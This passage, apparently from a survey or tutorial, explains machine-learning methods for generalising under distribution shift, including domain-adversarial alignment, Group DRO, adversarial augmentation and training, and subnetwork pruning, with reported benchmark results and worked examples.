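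For the two hospitals with perfectly aligned features, the bound gives 14 percentage points, far below the 60 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, but it still shows that better alignment raises the minimum possible error whenever label frequencies differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" in that case.

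The evidence from real training runs is less clear. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to too much alignment. However, Ganin and colleagues had noticed a similar slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it became much larger when they switched the discriminator off. Ordinary overfitting to the source domain may therefore explain part of the decline that Zhao and colleagues saw.

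### Perfect alignment with opposite labels

Equal label frequencies do not make alignment safe either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5.

Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains. If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can do better than guessing. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and 1 below 0.5 in the target. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier with no source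 errors is wrong on every target example.

In the Ben-David bound, alignment has reduced the divergence to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The lower bound based on label frequencies is zero here because half the labels are 1 in both domains, so this is a separate kind of failure. The extractor causes it by merging inputs that need different labels, mapping both −0.3 and 1.7 to 0.7. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) derives another lower bound that still applies when label frequencies match, and attributes DANN's failures to the same cause. Without target labels, the training objective cannot distinguish a good alignment from a reversed one.

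### Aligning each class separately

An obvious response is to align tumours with tumours and healthy scans with healthy scans. The conditional invariant adversarial network (CIAN), which later papers also call CDANN or CIDDG, does this for domain generalisation. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), it has one discriminator per class, which receives only that class's examples, and another that receives all the examples, reweighted so that each class is equally common in every domain. The extractor receives reversed gradients from all the discriminators.

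Matching features within each class removes the conflict over label frequencies, because two hospitals can have identical feature distributions within each class and still have different shares of tumours. It also rules out the reversed alignment in Zhao and colleagues' example, as long as both domains have labels. This condition holds for the training domains in domain generalisation, but not in unsupervised adaptation, where the target domain is unlabelled.

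Colored MNIST shows another advantage of class-specific discriminators. About half the images are red in both training domains, so DANN's discriminator cannot identify the domain from colour alone, and an extractor that kept only colour would already be perfectly aligned. Among images with the same label, however, colour agrees with the label for 90% of them in one domain and 80% in the other. A class-specific discriminator could use this difference to identify the domain 55% of the time, so training would push the extractor, at least weakly, to drop colour.

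Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that if conditional alignment holds across all domains, seen and unseen, meaning each class has the same feature distribution in every domain, then a classifier with no training errors makes no errors in the unseen domains. But CIAN can enforce this alignment only in the training domains. It also cannot help if the causal relation between inputs and labels changes, since no single predictor is then optimal in every domain.

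Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, reach a similar goal with a single discriminator. They measure the conflict with entropy, $H$, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. For features $h$, domain $d$ and label $y$,

$$H(d \mid h) \;\le\; H(d \mid y) + H(y \mid h).$$

Perfect invariance means the features contain no information about the domain, so $H(d \mid h) = H(d)$. The inequality then gives $H(y \mid h) \ge H(d) - H(d \mid y)$, where the right-hand side is the information the label carries about the domain. With equal numbers of scans from the two hospitals, this is 0.28 bits, so features that completely hide the hospital leave at least that much uncertainty about the diagnosis, even if the original scan leaves none.

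Perfect classification instead requires $H(y \mid h) = 0$, which limits $H(d \mid h)$ to $H(d \mid y)$. Akuzawa and colleagues' method, AFLAC, aims for exactly this much invariance. Its extractor minimises

$$L_y + \gamma\, D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(d \mid y)\;\|\;q(d \mid h)\,\right],$$

where $q(d \mid h)$ is the discriminator's prediction and $p(d \mid y)$ comes from counting training examples. For a scan with a tumour, the extractor tries to make the discriminator predict 20% and 80% for the two hospitals rather than 50% each. The features may then reveal as much about the hospital as the diagnosis does, but no more.

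The table gives average accuracy on held-out domains. The digits are rotated, and some are rarer at certain angles. WISDM contains motion data from different people, some of whom avoided strenuous activities such as jogging. IEMOCAP contains emotional speech by ten actors. The third column gives results for a version of AFLAC designed for full invariance.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DANN | AFLAC, full invariance | AFLAC |
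|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

Allowing for label frequencies added only 0.7 to 0.9 points on every dataset, and CIAN matched AFLAC on WISDM. It may help more by preventing very poor results. For one IEMOCAP actor, DANN scored 47.2%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training and 74.3% for AFLAC. DANN sometimes beat AFLAC with the right $\gamma$, but its accuracy could drop sharply at other values, and validation on the available domains did not always pick a good value.

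Rahman, Fookes and Sridharan (2021) combine both kinds of alignment in *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization*. They use one discriminator for all examples and one for each class, and add a loss that pulls features towards the centre of their own class and away from the others.

Conditional alignment still leaves a cost when the new domain has different label frequencies. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate the two effects in a bound on the risk $R_T$ in a new domain:

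$$R_T \;\le\; R_S + \sum_c |\pi_T(c) - \pi_S(c)|\, R_{S,c} + L \sum_c \pi_T(c)\, W_1(P_{T,c}, P_{S,c}).$$

$R_S$ is the risk on the training domains and $R_{S,c}$ is the risk on class $c$ within them. $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, $W_1$ measures how far its features have moved, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Perfect conditional alignment makes the last sum zero but does not remove the middle one. If a model misses 10% of tumours and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy scans, its error rises from 6% to 9% when the share of tumours rises from 20% to 80%. The bound in this case is 15%.

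Yeom and colleagues replace the discriminator with a loss that pulls each example's features towards the centres of the same class in other domains, in a training loop like MLDG's. They report state-of-the-art results, but their proof does not show that this loss controls the last sum, because the upper bound they derive includes the diameter of the whole feature space. The average distance between feature distributions can never exceed that diameter, whatever the loss.

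### Four ways to fail

A low score in a new domain does not reveal which part of the network is at fault. Galstyan and colleagues therefore freeze the trained features, fit new linear classifiers to them and divide the error into four parts:

- **Training set underfitting**: the model already makes errors on its training domains.
- **Test set inseparability**: even a classifier fitted to the test domains cannot separate their classes using these features.
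- **Training-test misalignment**: the test classes are separable, but no single classifier works for both the training and test domains.
- **Classifier non-invariance**: such a classifier exists, but training found a different one.

Suppose a model's error is 2% on the training domains and 30% on the test domains. A classifier fitted to the test domains has an error of 5% there, and one fitted to all the domains has 12%. The four parts of the 30% error are 2, 3, 7 and 18 points, so most of it comes from the final classifier. Galstyan and colleagues measured invariance in a similar way, by training linear classifiers to identify the domain.

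One study tested seven algorithms, including ERM, DANN and IRM, on data whose label frequencies did not differ between domains, so any failures were in addition to those described above. In its version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own random colour in each domain. All the algorithms, even ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable, but unseen domains usually remained easy to identify. Error on unseen domains was usually above 80%, mostly because of misalignment and the choice of classifier.

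The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between features and domain. With the penalty at the right strength, the features' invariance extended to the unseen domains, and test error fell to 9%, the same as training error. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and raised the training error.

On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, invariance did not correlate with error in unseen hospitals. For the better models, inseparability was the largest part of that error. As training went on, including under plain ERM, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, while the features often became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue in the unseen hospitals.

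Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only a linear classifier on them with ERM. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart, yet the test error was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained in full from random weights. They conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

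The coloured digits suggest that invariance is not sufficient, at least across the training domains, which is all a trainer can enforce. The frozen network did well with features that revealed the hospital, which suggests that invariance is not necessary either. But the experiment does not establish that avoiding invariance caused the improvement. The two networks had different architectures and only one was pretrained, and these differences could account for much of the gap. Galstyan and colleagues describe the causal link between invariance and poor features in unseen domains as unclear.

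## Training against worst-case data

In domain-adversarial training, the adversary is a network that guesses the domain. In a second family of methods, the adversary chooses the data instead. It finds examples, or mixtures of examples, on which the current model does badly, and the model trains on those. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) states the goal as

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)],$$

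where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distributions the model should be ready for. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ERM. If it contained every domain in which people might use the model, it would be the worst-case risk from the first section. In practice the trainer has to build $\mathcal{Q}$ from the training data, and everything depends on how.

On Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule still beats the shape rule if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only mixtures of the two training domains. The shape rule wins if $\mathcal{Q}$ instead contains all mixtures of four groups, formed by dividing the same images by colour and label. The colour rule is wrong on every image in two of these groups, while the shape rule is right on 75% of each group. But the trainer had to suspect colour already to choose these groups.

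The set can also be too large. If it includes the training data with their labels swapped, the safest policy is to guess.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain all mixtures of groups that the trainer names in advance, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The problem therefore reduces to minimising the loss $L_g$ of the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had, because the frequency of each combination may change as clinical practice does.

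The simplest algorithm would train on whichever group is currently worst, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 for waterbirds on water and 1.2 for waterbirds on land. With $\eta = 1$, the first weight update multiplies the weights by 1.22 and 3.32, then rescales them to 0.27 and 0.73. The next model update then counts the land group almost three times as heavily as the water group, however few images it has. Under ERM, the land group's weight would be its share of the data, about 0.05. Real step sizes are smaller: *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric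 CT Classification* (2026), which uses the same update on scans from four centres, sets $\eta$ to 0.01, so the same losses would have to persist for 100 weight updates to move the weights as far.

The weights add less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the models from $T$ steps gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

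### Networks that fit everything

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data for a large image network.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, Group DRO did no better than ERM under standard training. Both networks had fitted practically every training example in every group, including the blond men. When every group's training loss is zero, reweighting the groups changes nothing, so ERM's solution is already optimal for Group DRO. The errors appear only on new images, because memorising a rare example does not teach the network to recognise others like it.

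Waterbirds fits this explanation less well. Group DRO gained 17 points there even though both networks had perfect training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly and don't discuss this difference. Perhaps the weights affect training before the loss reaches zero, and so influence which of the many perfectly fitting networks it reaches.

The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The network must then misclassify some training examples, and ERM and Group DRO misclassify different ones. Regularisation without Group DRO made the problem worse. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified 97.6% of the training images correctly on average but only 35.7% in its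 worst group, while Group DRO classified 97.5% correctly in its worst group.

Models still generalised less well on small groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. A *group adjustment* accounts for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

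### What the worst case adds to balanced sampling

A trainer who has group labels could also sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balanced sampling achieves over 85% of Group DRO's gain on the two image datasets, which suggests that the worst-case objective matters less there than the group labels do. The case for Group DRO is stronger on MultiNLI, where the groups differ in difficulty as well as size and balanced sampling seems to overemphasise the rarest one.

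Would some cleverer choice of fixed weights do just as well? With convex losses it would, and Sagawa and colleagues prove it. In general it need not. Imagine three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the best worst case, but for any fixed weights one of the first two has an average of at most 0.5 and wins. (For networks, the earlier result of Arjovsky and colleagues on weighted averages guarantees only that the robust model is a point where the weighted loss has zero gradient, which need not be its minimum.)

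### Missing labels and hopeless groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and usually for validation examples too, since the trainer has to decide when to stop. The Waterbirds validation data are also better balanced than the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier without that advantage.

The group labels can be rough, though. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as glasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the exact labels and 37.8% for ERM.

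*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimates the groups, then runs Group DRO on pretrained models for tabular data. This avoids having to label the groups, but if the estimated groups don't separate examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, no mixture of them will resemble the shift.

Group DRO has a different problem when one group's loss cannot be made low. Suppose 30% of the labels in one hospital are random errors. No model can get the cross-entropy there below about 0.61, so lowering the loss in another hospital from 0.5 to 0.1 does not improve the Group DRO objective, and nearly all the weight ends up on the hospital with bad labels.

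Several recent methods penalise uneven group weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* and *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) both add a Kullback–Leibler penalty to stop the weights from collapsing onto one group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) starts from a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and equal weighting, and learns the penalty's strength. A very strong penalty gives balanced training and a zero penalty gives Group DRO. The usual way to choose the strength is to train one model for each candidate value, which takes a lot of compute and, as the paper notes, does not directly extend to data where most group labels are missing.

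### Adversarial data augmentation

Group DRO can only reweight existing training examples, so it cannot add sketches to a dataset of photographs. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) instead generate new examples, starting from a single training domain.

Their $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. This distance is the smallest average amount that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The amount an example moves is half the squared change in its features at the network's last hidden layer, or infinite if its label changes. Two images with the same label can therefore differ greatly in their pixels and still be close if the network represents them similarly.

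Because a hard limit on distance is difficult to enforce, the method charges a price $\gamma$ for distance instead. From an image $x_0$ with label $y$ and features $\phi(x_0)$, it looks for

$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_x \left\{ \ell(f_\theta(x), y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_0)\|^2 \right\}.$$

If the loss rises with slope $g$ along some feature, moving an image by $\delta$ along that feature raises the loss by about $g\delta$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma\delta^2/2$, so the best move is $\delta = g/\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ keeps the new image close to the old one. An image on which the network is already confident hardly moves, because the slope of the loss there is near zero.

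The full procedure is:

1. Train the network briefly on the current dataset (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Draw a random sample of images from the dataset and change the pixels of each by gradient steps that raise the expression above (15 steps).
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat the first three steps $K$ times, then train on the enlarged dataset.

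Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other datasets, including SYN, which contains computer-generated numbers, and USPS, which contains handwritten digits much like those in MNIST. The results below are for $\gamma = 1$.

| Test set | ERM | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
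| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Accuracy rose on the three distant domains and fell on USPS, the near one. Volpi and colleagues suggest that preparing for the worst case makes the method less suited to data like USPS.

Because the distance to the new domain is not known in advance, they also trained several models with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one for each test image. Their results do not clearly show that this is needed. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN was 32.8% with $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ and 34.0% with $\gamma = 10^4$, although the second penalty is ten billion times the first and should have kept the new images almost unchanged in feature space. The small, fixed number of gradient steps may limit the changes more than the penalty does, in which case the experiments do not test the theory very closely.

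On simulated street scenes, where the task was to label every pixel, the benefit depended heavily on the training data. For a model trained on a highway at night, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 13.1 to 21.8 on average over ten combinations of city and conditions. A model trained on a New York-like city in spring got worse in nine of ten combinations, and its average fell from 20.2 to 17.9. Dark images may leave more room for improvement.

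Later methods mostly try to produce larger or more varied changes to the training images. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) adds meta-learning and reports much better results than the original method on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN, with less improvement on USPS. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) favours new images on which the model is uncertain. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) replaces gradient steps on pixels with a module that changes an image's style, and credits its gains to the larger shifts this creates. *AdvST* (2023) returns to standard image transformations but tunes them adversarially. It finds that what helps on MNIST-M transfers poorly to SYN and vice versa, so no single kind of change works for every new domain, even among digits.

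### Small perturbations

Ordinary adversarial training uses a much smaller set. It lets each input change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, usually too little for a person to notice, and trains on the worst such change:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

Adversarial training was originally designed to defend against deliberate manipulation of inputs. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested whether it also helps with natural shifts, using four of the standard image datasets. They gave ordinary and perturbed images equal weight in training. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images.

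| Dataset | Training domains, ERM | Training domains, adversarial | New domain, ERM | New domain, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7% | 92.8% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| VLCS | 84.3% | 79.7% | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| OfficeHome | 77.1% | 72.0% | 58.9% | 52.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 86.7% | 71.6% | 44.1% | 27.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in the new domain every time. On every dataset but PACS, most of the drop also appeared in the training domains, so the method seems to reduce accuracy generally more than it creates a special weakness under shift. Resistance to perturbations partly carried over to the new domain. Against a strong standard attack, the adversarially trained PACS model scored 76.0% in its training domains and 56.7% in the new one, while the ERM model scored under 2% in both. On TerraIncognita, almost none of the resistance carried over, and accuracy under attack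 fell from 52.9% in the training domains to 4.0% in the new one.

Training for domain shift gives no protection against perturbations either. Zou and Liu, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, attacked models trained with several domain-generalisation methods. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy under attack was 1.4% for ERM, 1.2% for MLDG and 2.7% for class-conditional domain-adversarial training. Two methods they designed for both problems exceeded 53%. Their bound on the error under attack in a new domain depends partly on that domain's distance from the nearest mixture of training domains, which training cannot reduce.

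Adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why in linear regression. If perturbations are limited to a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon$, the worst one adds $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector to the error. Suppose a shortcut is nearly a copy of the invariant feature in the training data. A weight of 1 on the invariant feature then gives almost the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each feature. The added error is $\varepsilon$ in the first case and about $0.71\varepsilon$ in the second, so adversarial training favours using both.

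If the limit on the perturbation applies to each feature separately, the added error depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so the advantage disappears. It returns if the shortcut is larger in scale. With three times the scale, a weight of one third on the shortcut alone gives the same predictions, and the added error is only $\varepsilon/3$. Moayeri and colleagues examined twenty adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially when training had limited the overall length of the perturbation.

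Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that the effect can reverse. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the data against it with a separate limit on each feature, and trained a second classifier on the result. The second classifier relied less on the shortcut when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was extreme, this held only if the invariant feature was easy to learn.

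A small calculation suggests why. Let both features have a typical size of 1, and let the perturbation shift each by 0.2 against the label. The average of label times feature then falls from 1 to 0.8 for the invariant feature. For a shortcut that agrees with the label 70% of the time, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the shortcut loses half its signal while the invariant feature loses a fifth. At 95% agreement, the shortcut's average falls only from 0.9 to 0.7, so both features lose about a fifth. If the invariant feature is twice as large, it loses only a tenth, and the perturbation again weakens the shortcut more. Wang and colleagues tested on synthetic data, so Moayeri and colleagues' results on real networks are probably more relevant to photographs.

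The clearest success is in audio classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, with different devices and background noise. Adversarial training improved a standard precision score on the unperturbed test recordings by up to a relative 10.5%. Differences between microphones may be closer to small perturbations than the difference between a photograph and a sketch is. However, the method perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, which favours flat minima and could account for some of the gain.

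### Worst cases against ordinary variety

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines these sets by perturbing the examples inside each group to raise their loss, then weighting the groups by the resulting losses. This guards against having too few examples to represent a group well, but makes the set larger again.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 methods under the same conditions. It uses constructed shifts, which change attributes such as colour, lighting or hairstyle, sometimes several at once, and natural shifts from the iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 datasets. Random augmentation applies ordinary image changes without searching for the worst case. All the methods in the table use the same small ResNet.

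| Method | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Maximum-entropy version | 62.4% | 78.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Random augmentation | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |

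The worst-case methods made almost no difference on the constructed shifts, where random augmentation gained 9 points with a network trained from scratch and nearly 4 with a pretrained one. On natural shifts, the method of Volpi and colleagues gained 8 points with a pretrained network, slightly more than random augmentation, but nothing with a network trained from scratch. Some of random augmentation's lead on the constructed shifts may be due to a lucky choice of test, since both the augmentations and those shifts include changes of colour and brightness.

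## Selecting a subnetwork and training it

Subnetwork selection removes some of a network's weights in the hope of removing a shortcut with them, whereas worst-case training changes the data the network learns from. It uses *pruning*, a technique engineers use to make networks smaller. A *mask* $m$ has a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. The pruned network has the weights $m \odot \theta$, where $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the original weights $\theta$ entry by entry.

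A trained network can often lose many weights without losing accuracy. Pruning before training works less well, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) notes that the resulting network is often hard to train and less accurate than the full one. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* of Frankle and Carbin (2019) is that a large untrained network nevertheless contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. To find such a "winning ticket", one trains the full network, prunes it, resets the remaining weights to their starting values and trains them again. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) found that tickets from one data source are still partly useful on another. But this procedure is designed to find a small network that does well on the training distribution, so nothing in it discourages shortcuts.

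### Why fewer inputs can help

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) looked for subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts than the full network does. They started from a linear classifier with binary inputs, many of them spurious.

Suppose a classifier has 101 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The first is invariant and always equals the label. The other 100 are spurious, and in training each independently matches the label 90% of the time. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weights are proportional to 1 for the invariant input and 0.8 for each spurious one. In training, the spurious inputs nearly always add a large positive amount to the margin, so the classifier makes practically no errors. If they become random at test time, the classifier is wrong whenever 51 or more of them have the wrong sign, which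 happens 46% of the time.

A classifier restricted to one input would choose the invariant one, because using it gives no training errors, while using any other gives a 10% error rate. It would also make no errors at test time. Zhang and colleagues state the general result informally, that with enough spurious inputs, the sparse classifier does about as well as the ordinary one on the training distribution, and has a better margin and better accuracy outside it.

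The result assumes that the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Colored MNIST violates this assumption, and a classifier restricted to one input on that dataset would use colour rather than shape. Sparsity helps against many weak shortcuts, but almost any sparsity limit still leaves room for one strong shortcut.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

A network with a million weights has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible masks, far too many to try. Mask training therefore gives each weight a probability $\pi_i$ of staying in the network and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, while the weights themselves stay frozen. It minimises

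$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\,[L(m \odot \theta)] + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\alpha$ is the price of keeping a weight. In the version that *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes, every $\pi_i$ starts at 0.9.

Each entry of the mask is a coin toss, and a coin toss has no useful gradient. The *Gumbel-sigmoid* trick replaces it with a smooth substitute. For each weight, it draws a random number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

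$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $s_i$ usually comes to 0 or 1.

With $\pi_i = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a draw of $u_i = 0.5$ gives $s_i = 0.99$, so the weight keeps nearly its full value. A draw of $u_i = 0.05$ gives $s_i = 0.18$, which removes most of it. Since $s_i$ exceeds a half exactly when $u_i > 1 - \pi_i$, which happens with probability $\pi_i$, rounding $s_i$ would reproduce the coin toss. Without rounding, $s_i$ varies smoothly with $\pi_i$, so the gradient of the loss can reach the probabilities. At the end of training, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above a half.

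Roughly, the mask keeps a weight if removing it would raise the loss by more than $\alpha$. On biased data, that includes weights that carry a useful shortcut, so the choice of data for training the mask matters a great deal.

### Modular risk minimisation

Zhang and colleagues' method, *modular risk minimisation* (MRM), follows the lottery ticket procedure but learns the mask:

1. Train the full network from starting weights $\theta_0$.
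2. Freeze the trained weights and learn a sparse mask.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and retrain them.

The training loss can come from ERM or from another method, such as IRM, Group DRO or REx. REx penalises differences in loss between the training domains.

The *functional lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a full network contains a subnetwork that performs better out of distribution than the full network does. To test it, Zhang and colleagues used FullColoredMNIST, in which the ten digits are spuriously linked to colours. They trained a network on the biased data with ERM, then learned a mask using data distributed like the test data. This "oracle" mask picked out a subnetwork that recognised digits well.

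The oracle experiment supports the hypothesis, but a trainer without data from outside the training domains cannot use its method to find the subnetwork. A trainer with such data could also use them in other ways, such as retraining the last layer. MRM itself learns the mask from the training domains alone, so the oracle's success is not evidence that MRM works. *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) criticises MRM for relying on outside data, but only the oracle version does.

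The MRM paper tests the method on three constructed datasets. In Full-colored-mnist, 80% of the images in one training domain and 60% in the other have the background colour assigned to their digit, and the rest have random colours. Colored-object uses the same percentages for objects cut out of photographs. Scene-object places such objects on real scenes, with 90% and 70% on their assigned scene. Test backgrounds are random in all three datasets. Each table cell gives test accuracy for the full network, then for the subnetwork that MRM selects.

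| Training loss | Full-colored-mnist | Colored-object | Scene-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% / 81.0% | 59.2% / 60.7% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| IRM | 78.0% / 89.3% | 62.9% / 64.5% | 36.9% / 36.9% |
| REx | 87.8% / 92.2% | 64.7% / 64.5% | 36.7% / 36.7% |
| Group DRO | 62.9% / 80.5% | 66.8% / 66.2% | 31.3% / 29.4% |

MRM raised ERM's accuracy by 19 points on the digits, but changed it little on the objects and sometimes lowered it. Networks trained only on random backgrounds scored 75.8% on Colored-object and 45.5% on Scene-object, so there was room for improvement. MRM may have helped little because the networks fitted practically every training image in both object tasks. If a network has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, using the mask to remove the shortcut does little to lower the training loss.

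Selection also fails if the network never learned the invariant feature. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested MRM on images with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9, where the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training. When the upper digits were randomised, the selected subnetworks did no better than guessing. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports a similar failure at a correlation of 99.9%, where even a method that used unbiased data could not find a good subnetwork. Fine-tuning the weights of a selected subnetwork improved it considerably, which is a reason to train further after selection.

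### Sparsity throughout training

In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to learning the mask after ordinary training, because a large network may come to rely entirely on spurious and random features, leaving the weights on the invariant features close to zero. Pruning would then remove those weights, and retraining the rest could not bring them back.

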